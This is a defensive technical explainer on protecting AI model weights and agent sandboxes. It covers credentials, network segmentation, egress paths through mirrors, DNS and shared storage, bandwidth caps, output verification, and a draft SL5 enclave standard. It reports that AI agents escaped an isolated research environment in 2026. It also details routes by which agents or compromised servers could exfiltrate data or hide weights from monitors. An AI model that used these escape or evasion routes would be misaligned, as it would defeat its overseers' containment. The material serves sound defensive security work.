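Outside evaluators are harder to fit into this scheme because they use computers that the developer does not manage. Rose and colleagues describe a portal for such users that needs no special software on their devices. The portal can inspect a device only while it is connected, and not very thoroughly, so the developer has good reason to let outside evaluators do less through it.

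One gateway around a group of servers is easier to install than one in front of each server, but it may not protect each server individually. Users may also be able to see servers they have no permission to use.

NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available products. A developer can therefore buy most of the parts, but building a working example doesn't test whether it would withstand an attack by a state's intelligence service.

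Zero trust has weak points. An attacker who has both a researcher's credentials and her laptop may still reach everything she can. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on such accounts, and warn that an attacker could learn from the access rules which accounts are worth taking over, so the rules also need strict protection. All work also depends on the policy engine. If it fails, nobody can connect, and a company that keeps an emergency way around it has to guard that route as carefully as the engine.

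### Identities for agents and other programs

A training program may run for weeks and cannot press a hardware key each time a session expires, so it needs a workload identity. In early RBAC work, Sandhu and colleagues noted that a user could be an autonomous agent, but they kept to human users for simplicity.

Zero trust requires both programs and people to prove who they are. In 2020, Rose and colleagues still considered how to do this an open issue for software agents that help run a network's security. They warned that an agent may face a weaker check than a person, such as a single secret key instead of multifactor authentication. An attacker could steal the key, or trick the agent into using its access on the attacker's behalf.

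A safer design gives each run of an agent its own credential. Suppose a coding agent starts run 4127 to fix a bug. The service that launches the run issues a credential that identifies the run and the engineer responsible. The credential permits access to one code repository and one test server, and expires after two hours. If the agent leaks it, whoever finds it gets only that access, and only until it expires. If the agent tries to open the weight store, the store denies the request and logs which run made it.

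The agent should have only the permissions that the engineer holds and the task requires. It should not use her login, because it would then have all her active permissions and the logs would attribute its actions to her.

Some systems give many runs the same credential because it is easier to manage. OpenAI's environment had such a credential in the 2026 incidents. Suppose 1,000 runs each need to write to their own results folder. With separate credentials, the system permits 1,000 combinations of run and folder. A shared credential has to cover every folder, so each run can write to all of them, and the system permits one million combinations (1,000 × 1,000).

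When 1,000 runs share one credential, the log shows the same name for every action, so investigators cannot tell from that name which run deleted a file or contacted an outside server. Disabling the credential stops all 1,000 runs, so staff may hesitate to do it over one suspicious log entry, which gives a misbehaving agent more time.

Separate credentials help only if agents cannot obtain each other's. If 1,000 runs can all read the file that holds the credentials, each run can use any of them, as if they all shared one. The service that issues credentials needs the same protection as the policy engine, since anyone who controls it can create an identity with any permission the service can grant.

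### The limits of roles

Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected roles to be easy to administer because the duties of a doctor or a bank teller change slowly. An administrator would mostly add people to roles when they joined and remove them when they left. Roles are less easy to administer at an AI developer, where new models and projects keep adding things to protect. Six jobs, ten models and three stages of work could produce 6 × 10 × 3 = 180 roles if each combination needed its own. Sandhu and colleagues had already described large systems with hundreds or thousands of roles.

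When a researcher needs one file outside her role, an administrator can create a role just for her, which adds to the number of roles, or put her in an existing role that permits more than she needs. The second option is quicker. But if nobody removes her from that role when the task ends, she keeps the extra access, and the next exception adds to it.

Reviewers may not notice permissions that people have accumulated or inherited. The 2001 proposal requires every RBAC system to be able to list who holds a role, but it makes listing a role's permissions optional because many well-accepted products lacked that feature. A security team using such a product could list every research lead but could not easily find out that research leads can read the weights. A developer choosing a system for weights should require both features.

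Attribute-based rules address part of the problem. They decide each request from facts about the user, the device, the data and the circumstances, of which the user's role may be one. A single rule could replace a separate researcher role for each project:

```
Allow a user to read checkpoint c only if:
  the user's active role is interpretability researcher
  the user's project is the project that owns c
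  the laptop is managed by the company and up to date
  the user's approved task has not expired
```

Rose and colleagues advise against giving people privileges just because they fit a role, and want each person's privileges set individually. This is more precise, but it brings back some of the work that roles were meant to save. A reasonable compromise is to use the role to set the maximum privileges a person can have, and attributes to narrow them for each request.

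Attribute rules have drawbacks too. Anyone who can edit a user's project in the staff database can now grant access to weights, so that database becomes part of the security system. Access is also harder to review because, unlike in a fixed role matrix, the set of people who can read a checkpoint may change with the time of day or the state of a laptop.

Neither roles nor attributes control what people do with data once they have read it. Military systems that label data by secrecy restrict writing as well as reading, so a user cannot copy secret information into a less secret file. RBAC has no such rule built in, although Sandhu and colleagues note that an organisation can combine the two systems and require each request to satisfy both. RBAC also does not control sequences of actions, so a role that permits reading each of a checkpoint's hundred files permits reading all of them in one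 night.

A policy engine that compares each request with a user's past behaviour may help. Rose and colleagues expect such an engine to detect and refuse requests outside the user's normal pattern. It should work well when an evaluator's account suddenly requests weight files. But an interpretability researcher may load whole checkpoints every week, so a theft through her account could look like ordinary work. Whether the theft succeeds then depends on where the network lets the data go.

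## How do network segmentation and virtual firewalls keep systems apart?

A checkpoint crosses a network as packets, small blocks of data that each carry the addresses of a sender and a receiver. Segmentation and firewalls block some of these packets. RAND recommends both as baseline controls for AI training environments in the cloud. The protection they give depends on where the filter runs and which services connect the segments.

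### A packet's path between two virtual machines

Suppose an agent's sandbox runs in one virtual machine and a package mirror runs in another. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of public software packages, so other machines don't have to download them from the internet. The two machines communicate over a virtual network, which exists only in software. Each has a virtual network card that connects to a virtual switch, as Chandramouli explains in NIST's guidance, *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for Virtual Machine (VM) Protection* (2016). The switch is part of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, and connects to the host's physical network card.

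When the agent requests a package, the request travels as follows:

1. The sandbox's operating system divides the request into packets and hands them to the virtual network card. Each packet states five things: the source address, the destination address, a port number at each end (which identifies the program there) and the protocol.
2. A filter between the virtual card and the virtual switch compares these five values with the sandbox's outbound rules.
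3. If a rule permits the connection, the filter records it and passes the packet on. If no rule permits it, the filter discards the packet.
4. If the mirror is on the same host, the switch forwards the packet straight to it. If not, the packet goes out through the physical card and across the data centre to the mirror's host.
5. A filter in front of the mirror checks the mirror's inbound rules and delivers or discards the packet.
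6. The platform writes the result to a log.

The rules for this example could be very short:

```
SANDBOX, outbound
  to the mirror, TCP, port 443      allow
  everything else                   discard

MIRROR, inbound
  from sandboxes, TCP, port 443     allow
  everything else                   discard
```

The sandbox needs no inbound rule to receive the package. Most virtual firewalls are stateful, meaning they track permitted connections and let the replies through. A rule that allows one machine to contact another therefore allows data to flow both ways.

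Checking every packet against every rule would be slow. *VFP* (Firestone, 2017) describes a packet filter that by then ran on more than a million hosts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The filter stores a decision for each new connection, so later packets on that connection skip the full set of rules.

Firewalls differ in what traffic they allow by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its virtual firewall a security group. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new group refuses all incoming connections but permits all outgoing ones. That suits a web server, where most of the danger comes from outside, but it is the wrong default for a sandbox or a weight store, where the developer mainly wants to stop things from getting out. Security group rules can only permit traffic, and AWS combines the rules of every group attached to a machine, so attaching another group can add access but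 never remove it.

The log in step 6 records connections but not their contents. One of AWS's sample records shows a successful remote login that exchanged 54 packets (8,855 bytes) in 112 seconds. If the firewall had refused the login, the record would be marked REJECT. Such a log can show a large transfer or a series of refused attempts, but not whether a permitted transfer contained test results or part of a checkpoint. To find that out, the developer has to copy the packets themselves to an analysis program, which Chandramouli recommends for traffic in both directions.

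### From segments to individual machines

The simplest kind of segment is a subnet, a range of addresses whose machines can usually contact each other directly. Traffic to another subnet passes through a router, where a firewall can check it. In a public cloud, a customer's subnets belong to a virtual private cloud, a network that the platform keeps separate from other customers' networks even though they share hardware.

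Data centres keep segments separate on shared cables by labelling their traffic. A virtual local area network (VLAN) has a 12-bit label, which allows about 4,000 segments, too few for a developer that wants a separate segment for each of 5,000 simultaneous tests. VXLAN, a newer method, wraps each packet in an outer packet with a 24-bit label, which allows about 16 million segments. Chandramouli recommends this approach for large data centres and lists as an advantage that physical firewalls need only one rule to let all the wrapped traffic through. However, a firewall with only that rule does not distinguish permitted connections between virtual machines from forbidden ones, so another filter has to.

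Network engineers call traffic across the outer boundary "north-south" and traffic between internal machines "east-west". A firewall at the edge inspects only north-south traffic, so it misses an intruder who moves from a staff login server to the weight store.

Segmentation restricts traffic between segments but leaves traffic within each segment open. If 200 sandboxes share a subnet with no internal filtering, each can contact 199 others, for a total of 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible connections. Per-workload segmentation, or microsegmentation, gives every machine its own filter. If each sandbox may contact only the mirror, only 200 connections are possible.

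Writing 200 rules by hand would be error-prone, so AWS lets administrators specify a security group in a rule instead of an address. A single rule that lets the mirror accept connections from the "sandbox" group also covers each new sandbox added to the group.

AWS's default security group works against isolation. According to AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, it lets its members contact each other and allows all outgoing traffic. Virtual machines use this group unless the customer creates another one, according to AWS's *Restricting a VPC's outbound traffic*. A script that doesn't specify a group could start 200 sandboxes that can all reach one another, and the internet too if their network has a route there.

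### Which compromise switches the filter off?

A filter can run in several places, and the choice determines what an attacker must take over to disable it.

| Location of the filter | What the attacker must control to disable it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the guest (the virtual machine itself) | The guest's administrator account | An agent often has that account |
| In a separate firewall virtual machine | That machine or the host's hypervisor | A machine that moves to another host can lose its rules |
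| In the host's hypervisor | The hypervisor | A break-out from a guest may defeat the sandbox and the filter together |
| On a separate network card | The card, or the host if the card takes orders from it | Limited capacity for complex rules |
| In a physical appliance | The appliance | Misses traffic that stays within one host |

Evaluators often give an agent full control of its virtual machine because the test requires it. The agent can then change any firewall inside that machine. Such a firewall may prevent accidents, but it should not count as part of the sandbox.

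Chandramouli points out that a hostile virtual machine cannot observe or alter a filter in the hypervisor, and that the filter's rules follow a machine when it moves to another host. With a separate firewall machine, staff have to set up the same rules on the new host or the moved machine loses its protection. The remaining risk is a flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual switch. The switch has to interpret packets from machines that the developer does not trust, and a mistake in that code can give an attacker control of the host.

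A filter on a separate card might keep working after an attacker takes over the host, but only if the card has its own management connection and ignores commands from the host. Many cards do not meet these conditions. In Azure's design, software on the host makes the filtering decisions and loads them onto the card to save time, so whoever controls the host controls what the card permits. The developer should ask any supplier that advertises filtering "in hardware" who can change the filter.

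A physical firewall appliance is the hardest of these to reach from a guest virtual machine. Traffic between two virtual machines on one host does not pass through the appliance unless the developer sends it out to the appliance and back, a detour known as hairpinning. The detour adds delay, and staff must update the appliance's rules as virtual machines move.

It is sensible to filter a sandbox's network traffic both in the hypervisor and, independently, on the cluster's network. An agent that breaks out to the host can switch off the hypervisor filter but still has to get past the one on the network. OpenAI adopted two such layers for high-risk work after its July 2026 incident.

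Both layers still fail if they share a control plane and an attacker takes it over. Azure lets only its own controllers program the filter, so virtual machines cannot change it, but the design assumes that the controllers can be trusted. Chandramouli recommends encrypting management traffic and giving it its own virtual switches, physical network cards and physical connections.

### When a permitted service becomes a route out

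A sandbox with a correct firewall can still reach the internet if the mirror serves as a transitive path. A little notation shows why. Let E be the set of permitted connections, in which the pair (a, b) means that a may contact b. Suppose the developer permits two:

```
E  = { (sandbox, mirror), (mirror, internet) }
```

The pair (sandbox, internet) is not in E, so a review of the sandbox's rules would find nothing wrong. The transitive closure, E*, also includes every pair joined by a chain of permitted connections:

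```
E* = { (sandbox, mirror), (mirror, internet), (sandbox, internet) }
```

The guarantee that the developer needs is that (sandbox, internet) is absent from E*. Its absence from E is not enough.

A pair in E* is only a possible route, because each system along the way has to pass the traffic on. An ordinary mirror does this to a limited extent when it fetches a package it lacks from the internet at a sandbox's request. A flaw in the mirror's software may let an agent make it fetch other things or take control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a service of this kind.

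The most reliable remedy is to fill the mirror in advance and remove its outbound connection:

```
E  = { (sandbox, mirror) }
E* = { (sandbox, mirror) }
```

An agent that takes over this mirror gains the mirror's files but no further network access. The main advantage of this argument is that it holds even if the mirror's software has flaws. It does depend on the filter and the hypervisor, because an agent that breaks either one can add connections that aren't in the diagram.

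The developer still has to get packages into the mirror. A staging machine with internet access can download and scan them, then save them as a read-only disk image. The test system starts a new mirror from that image for each test and deletes the mirror afterwards. If the staging machine instead connected to a mirror that agents had already used, a compromised mirror could send it malicious replies and perhaps reach the internet through that machine.

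Staff who build an image in advance have to predict which software packages a test will need, which is hard because packages often depend on particular versions of dozens of others. A researcher who needs something else must wait for a new image. The image also lacks security fixes released after staff made it. And if an agent fails a task because a package is missing, evaluators may underestimate what the model can do.

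GitLab, which sells software development tools, recommends in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) that the mirror connect only to the package registries it serves, and that the sandbox have no access to the mirror's administrative functions. An agent that controls the mirror can then contact far fewer sites. However, it still has a narrow route out, because those registries are on the internet and accept uploads from account holders.

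GitLab also advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. By that standard, a mirror used by agents needs updates as urgently as a public website does.

### What AI clusters add

AI clusters have many more shared services than this example. OpenAI described part of the problem in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published two years before its agents escaped. It called "airgap" an underspecified term that understates the compromises involved in running connected services. It proposed that the most sensitive AI systems be able to work disconnected from the internet, and that the networks used to manage them have similar protection. It also wanted cloud companies to isolate their customers from one another, so that an intruder in one customer's systems could not steal weights from another's. OpenAI considered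 these measures necessary in 2024 but said they would need research and investment, so the paper isn't evidence that it had built them.

#### Fast interconnects

During training, accelerators in different machines constantly exchange intermediate results. To save time, many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system in each transfer. This traffic may therefore bypass filters in the operating system or the virtual switch.

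Some of these networks, such as InfiniBand, have their own addresses and their own way of dividing machines into groups. If a developer carefully configures its ordinary firewall but leaves the fast network as one group, that network will have almost no internal boundaries.

The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators to encrypt what they send each other. This protects against someone tapping the cable, but an accelerator that holds the right key can still send data to another one. Thiergart and colleagues partly address this by placing experiments run by AI models outside the Weight Enclaves. A developer with weaker security can apply the same idea by keeping sandboxes off the training interconnect, which most agent tests do not need.

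#### Shared storage

Shared storage can connect two segments that have no permitted route between them. Suppose a sandbox saves its results to a storage server, and an analysis machine with internet access later reads them:

```
E = { (sandbox, storage), (analysis, storage), (analysis, internet) }
```

No chain of permitted connections leads from the sandbox to the internet, because the storage server never initiates connections. Data can still get out through a file that the sandbox writes to the storage server and the analysis machine reads. If the file exploits a flaw in the analysis software, it can cause that machine to send data to the internet.

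To find such routes, the developer has to trace data flows as well as connections. Each permitted connection can carry data both ways, so the strictest check adds the reverse of every pair in E. This will flag many harmless routes, and staff can then rule out those where a system demonstrably cannot pass data on, for example because the sandbox's folder is write-only and the analysis machine runs offline.

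#### Schedulers and monitoring

A scheduler assigns jobs to machines, so it needs permission to start programs on all of them. Anyone who takes it over can run code in every segment it serves. If the same scheduler starts evaluation sandboxes and training jobs that load weights, it connects the two segments the developer most wants to separate. Using a separate scheduler for each segment is somewhat less efficient, because idle machines in one cannot take work from the other.

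Monitoring systems can link otherwise separate parts of a network because every machine sends them data. If sandboxes and weight servers report to the same log collector, an agent that compromises the collector controls a machine connected to the weight servers. The collector should therefore be able to receive reports but not open connections to the machines that send them.

#### Name lookup

Before a program can contact another machine by name, it queries a name server for the machine's address. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to other name servers on the internet. The sender can put data in the query, and the reply can carry data back. Name lookup therefore works as a slow internet connection, even when the firewall blocks every other kind.

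AWS's security groups cannot block queries to its built-in name server, and AWS's *Flow logs limitations* lists these queries among the traffic that flow logs omit. A developer could remove every outbound rule from a sandbox, see nothing suspicious in the logs and still leave a route out through name lookups. AWS has a separate firewall for these lookups. A stricter solution is a name server that resolves only the names of the few internal machines a sandbox may contact and never forwards queries.

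Security groups also don't filter traffic to the instance metadata service. A virtual machine uses this service to read information about itself, which can include temporary credentials for other cloud services. If the developer gives the sandbox's machine no cloud permissions, an agent gains little by querying the service.

### Why rules decay

Firewall rules tend to loosen over time, much as roles accumulate permissions. An exception that an engineer added for one afternoon often stays, because removing it brings no visible benefit and may break something that now depends on it.

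Cloud defaults also persist because they are hard to change once a network is in use. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes widely used configuration benchmarks, recommends that default security groups permit no traffic. It also warns that changing them in a network already in use takes great care, according to Tenable's *6.5 Ensure the default security group of every VPC restricts all traffic*. It is far easier to restrict them before the first machine starts.

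Administrators may also make segments too large. Chandramouli describes "VLAN sprawl", in which administrators extend a segment across many hosts so that virtual machines can move freely among them. Each extension gives more machines direct access to one another.

Private links between networks are another source of forgotten access. They keep traffic off the public internet, which makes them useful for moving weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists them, along with egress restrictions, among OpenAI's protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI's 2026 incident report names them among the routes that can lead out of an isolated environment. A private link protects data from outsiders, but it also adds a pair to E, and every system at the far end may have connections of its own.

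Automatic tools cannot always detect mistakes. Microsoft decided not to build conflict detection into Azure's filter because it could not tell an accidental override of one team's rules from a deliberate one. Staff can partly solve this by recording an owner, a reason and an expiry date for every exception. They should also check that open connections end when the exception does, because AWS notes that the effect of some rule changes depends on how the platform tracks existing connections.

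### Calculating and testing reachability

A developer can calculate E* from its rules. Starting with the sandbox, a program lists every system that the sandbox may contact, then every system that those may contact, and continues until the list stops growing. This is fast even for large networks. Suppose the mirror has no outbound connection and the other rules are:

```
sandbox        ->  mirror, name server, log collector
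log collector  ->  dashboard
name server    ->  internet
```

The first step of the calculation shows that the sandbox can directly reach the mirror, the name server and the log collector. The second step shows that it can reach the dashboard and the internet through those systems, with name lookups providing the route to the internet. After the developer stops the name server from forwarding queries, a new calculation no longer shows a route to the internet.

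A month later, an engineer lets the dashboard contact the internet so that it can send alerts to staff phones. The request does not mention the sandbox, and a reviewer would probably approve it. The calculation immediately shows the new route from the sandbox through the log collector and dashboard to the internet. A developer should run this calculation on every change before it takes effect. In this case, the dashboard could send alerts through a separate service that accepts only short messages in a fixed format.

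The result is only as accurate as the list of connections, so it will miss any built-in name server, newly plugged-in cable or route over the fast interconnect that nobody listed. Developers therefore need to test the network too. A test machine with the same rules as a sandbox can try to contact forbidden destinations, and staff can check that each attempt fails and is logged. Thiergart and colleagues include regular exfiltration tests in their draft but leave the frequency to each organisation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI is adding automated probes that check whether its controls still work, and it uses AI models to look for unintended connections between its systems.

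Logs can show where the network differs from the plan. Since June 2026, AWS's flow logs have been able to record the sending workload's label and the next point on the traffic's route, according to AWS's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next-hop fields*. If a sandbox's traffic passes through a system that is missing from the calculated list, the list is wrong. A simpler tool, AWS's *vpc-default-security-group-closed*, flags any default security group that contains a rule.

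A failed connection attempt shows only that one route was closed when the test ran. An agent might later find a flaw in a service on another route and use it to relay traffic. Calculating E* is more useful here because it can cover the worst case, in which every service relays whatever it receives. If (sandbox, internet) is absent from E* even then, a new flaw in one of those services does not open a route.

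A public model cannot meet that standard, because a chain of permitted connections always leads from its weights to its customers. The developer can limit only what passes through that chain and how fast.

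## How can the amount of data leaving a weight store be limited?

A large model's weights are so big that a thief who has broken into the weight store still needs a fast connection to copy them. A hard cap on outbound data removes that fast connection. The cap slows all traffic equally, so there is no need to tell a thief from an honest user. It can keep working after logins, roles and firewall rules have failed, provided the attacker cannot raise it.

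### How a cap turns size into time

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has one terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing this size by the cap on the outbound data rate gives the minimum time needed to copy the weights over the network.

| Cap on outbound data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
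| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |

Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, an attacker could finish copying the weights before anyone has read the first alert. Limiting the connection to 1 Mbit/s gives staff three months to notice the theft and cut the connection. At 100 kbit/s, copying the weights would take far longer than four months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

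A cap on outbound data has to apply to the combined traffic of all connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server were capped separately at 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 10 Gbit/s and copy the weights in 13 minutes.

File size also overstates the protection, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that thieves can compress weights much further than developers do for ordinary use. If a thief shrank the file to a quarter of its size, the 93 days would become 23. A developer should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model.

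The location of a cap on the outgoing data rate matters, as it does for a firewall, because an attacker who controls a server can lift a limit that runs as software on that server. A separate device that physically cannot send data faster than the cap is much harder to defeat from the server.

### Making room for customers' answers

A public service has to send its answers out through the same boundary. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes 17 bits, or about two bytes. A service that produces a million tokens a second therefore sends out 16 megabits a second, which adds up to a terabyte in about six days. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would limit it to 62,500 tokens a second. Images and video would need far more bandwidth than text.

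A cap that is low enough to protect the weights may therefore be too low for the service. One option is to compress the answers, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a developer could do this. The paper starts with arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to more likely text. The sender and receiver both run the same small language model to estimate how likely each token is. A token with a probability of one half takes about one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

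Common compression software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, while arithmetic coding with a language model can reach about a tenth on text such as Wikipedia. Rinberg and colleagues roughly halved the size of compressed model answers by adapting the small model used for compression to the answers' subject matter. Asking the large model to shorten its answer before compressing it reduced the size to about 3 percent of the original.

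If a million tokens make about four megabytes of plain text, compressing the text to a tenth of its size would bring the example service down to about 3 Mbit/s, and compressing it to 3 percent would bring it down to about 1 Mbit/s. At 1 Mbit/s, sending a terabyte takes about three months. A gateway outside the protected area could unpack the answers, so customers would not need special software. But the developer would pay for extra computing at both ends, and rewriting answers to make them shorter would change what customers receive.

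Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more extreme method, in which a small model attempts a problem and then asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Only the ten answers, one bit each, cross the boundary, because the large model's side can run the same small model to work out the questions. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the large model had solved, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones once it had the answers.

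Most of this improvement seems to come from the small model's extra thinking. On school mathematics questions, it recovered 19 percent of such problems when it answered its own questions and 23 percent with the large model's help. On competition problems, it recovered 11 percent alone and 7 percent with help. The ten bits made the largest difference in geometry, where they raised the recovery rate from 28 to 37 percent. Ordinary compression looks like the more practical way to lower a cap, because it delivers the large model's whole answer.

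### Checking that answers are real model output

The developer can also check the data that leaves. But a compromised model server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of its responses, a technique called steganography. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable text would miss this, because the sentences can look normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a check that uses the way models choose words. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one with the help of pseudorandom numbers. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should pick nearly the same tokens every time. The check has three steps:

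1. The gateway that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
2. An isolated verification server repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers, using a trusted copy of the model and code.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the repeated calculation.

The verification server already has the complete answer, so it can calculate the probabilities for every position at once, which is several times faster than generating the answer token by token. It also needs to check only a small sample of answers. At two kilobytes per answer, an attacker would need at least 500 million answers to send out a terabyte, so checking one in a million would still cover about 500 of them. Which answers are checked has to stay secret, or the attacker could put data only in the unchecked ones.

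Even an honest server can produce different outputs when it runs the same input twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could change in this way. The verification server has to accept these differences, so an attacker can hide data in them.

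This gives an upper limit on the leak. If A(t) is the set of tokens that the check would accept at position t, then:

```
bits hidden in an answer  ≤  sum of log2 |A(t)| over all positions t
```

If the check accepts only one token at a position, the server can't hide any data there (log₂ 1 = 0 bits). If it accepts two, the server can hide at most one bit. So if 2 positions in every 100 have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, 100 tokens can hide at most 2 bits, compared with about 1,700 without the check.

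The experiments used 500 prompts and four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the data that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. This slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example service above, a theft that takes six days would take more than three years.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 percent in the abstract but as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, even the lower figure would mean 100 false alarms a second in a service that produces a million tokens a second, so the security team would need a way to combine them.

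Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) address this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They tested the 2025 rule by having it raise an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. It raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of simulated streams of 250 honest answers each, and it missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed. The test is somewhat harsh, because the 2025 paper left each security team to decide how to combine the results.

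Counting the answers that contain a mismatch would not help much, since 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore also measure how close the leading tokens were. Rounding can easily explain a mismatch between two tokens that were almost tied, but it rarely explains one where the gap was wide. Their monitor keeps a running score of the evidence and updates it after each answer:

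```
new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A = 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a wide gap, otherwise 0
q = a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers do
λ = how strongly the monitor reacts, at most 0.5 / q
```

Suppose q is 10 percent and λ has its highest value, 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attack raises the mismatch rate to 50 percent, the score typically grows from 1 to 200 in about ten answers.

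The real monitor averages seven such scores for different gap widths and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software remain similar to those used to set q, so a developer would have to recalibrate the monitor after changing any of them.

In all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, the monitor detected a server without the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. A server with the seed can confine its changes to near-ties, which makes them harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every such attack that hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose unaltered answers vary more, it detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

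At 0.030 bits per token, the example service would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, so output verification protects weights much better than it protects small secrets. Both studies also used small models, so the figures may not hold for models many times their size.

Verification creates another target because the verification server needs its own copy of the weights. But that server does not have to answer customers, so the developer can isolate it much more strictly than the model server. The scheme assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the logs or the verification server, and that no data leaves by another route. It does not prevent distillation, which uses the model's genuine answers.

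### Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

A developer that uses a model only inside the company can set a much lower cap on outgoing data. Version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, from March 2026, is designed around this case. Its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the attack with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

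The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to plan, so Thiergart and colleagues started with the requirements that need the most time, and version 0.1 is far from complete.

The design puts Weight Enclaves inside a larger network that has no outside connections:

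```
SL5 NETWORK: no outside connections, may span several sites
    staff terminals, experiments run by AI models

        ^
        |  hardware cap on outbound data
        |
    WEIGHT ENCLAVE: one building
        weights, training, model servers
        signed code only
```

Each Weight Enclave stays within one building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. It runs only code on an approved list. Staff must test each program and sign it with a cryptographic code that proves who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave because it would let someone run unreviewed commands.

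Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to measure how a model represents a certain idea. She writes and tests a program outside the enclave, perhaps on a less sensitive model. Once the program passes its tests and is signed, the enclave runs it on the protected weights and sends back a small table of results. If she finds a mistake, she has to repeat the process. One of the design's main drawbacks is that this is much slower than working with the weights interactively.

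The draft sets looser rules outside the enclaves, where staff and AI models can try out unreviewed code on confined machines with few privileges. This allows an automated researcher to run experiments without direct access to the weights.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits the rate of outbound data. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the last defence, which should work even if nobody detects the theft. The limit also constrains a model that tries to copy itself out, although version 0.1 has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

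The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff need, and the draft requires other controls when the weights are too small for this. The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move into the enclave. The enclave can remove a model's reasoning text and send out only its answers, or combine many results into one. It can also send out a short plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside write the code.

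Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. A courier delivering one terabyte a day averages 93 Mbit/s, almost a hundred times the speed of a 1 Mbit/s link. The disks bypass the cap, so their safety depends on who can approve a shipment and who holds the key. The draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on weights, one of whom must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

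Links between sites in the wider network pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The draft also requires metal-shielded racks in the enclaves, because electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby spy could record. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might be able to vary these signals to send data out.

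The single-building rule is hardest on companies that train a model across several sites, because machines at different sites have to exchange large updates regularly. A one-terabyte update would take 2.5 years to leave an enclave at 100 kbit/s. The draft says that such training may be infeasible under its rules, and speculates that some kinds of training could exchange updates on disks once a day.

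Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the rule is necessary, because they do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand this adversary, even with several encryption devices. They have asked for evidence that could change the requirement. They have not set a value for the cap, which they say depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

A public service cannot run behind the air gap, so a developer that sells access to a model has to keep a copy of its weights elsewhere, with weaker protection.

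### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

A cap on outgoing data slows a thief down, and encryption can make a stolen copy useless. Encryption at rest protects weights on a disk, but it fails if the attacker takes over a program that is allowed to use the key. The developer should therefore store the key separately from the weights and release it only to approved machines.

Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between sites or accelerators, but not against an attacker who controls the machine at either end.

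For encryption in use, confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside an area that the hardware closes off from the rest of the machine. Before sending weights there, the developer needs proof that the area is genuine and runs the right software. Attestation provides this proof. In the SL5 draft's design, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator, which serves as its identity.
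2. When the accelerator starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record with a protected key.
3. The weight store checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If either is wrong, it refuses to send anything.
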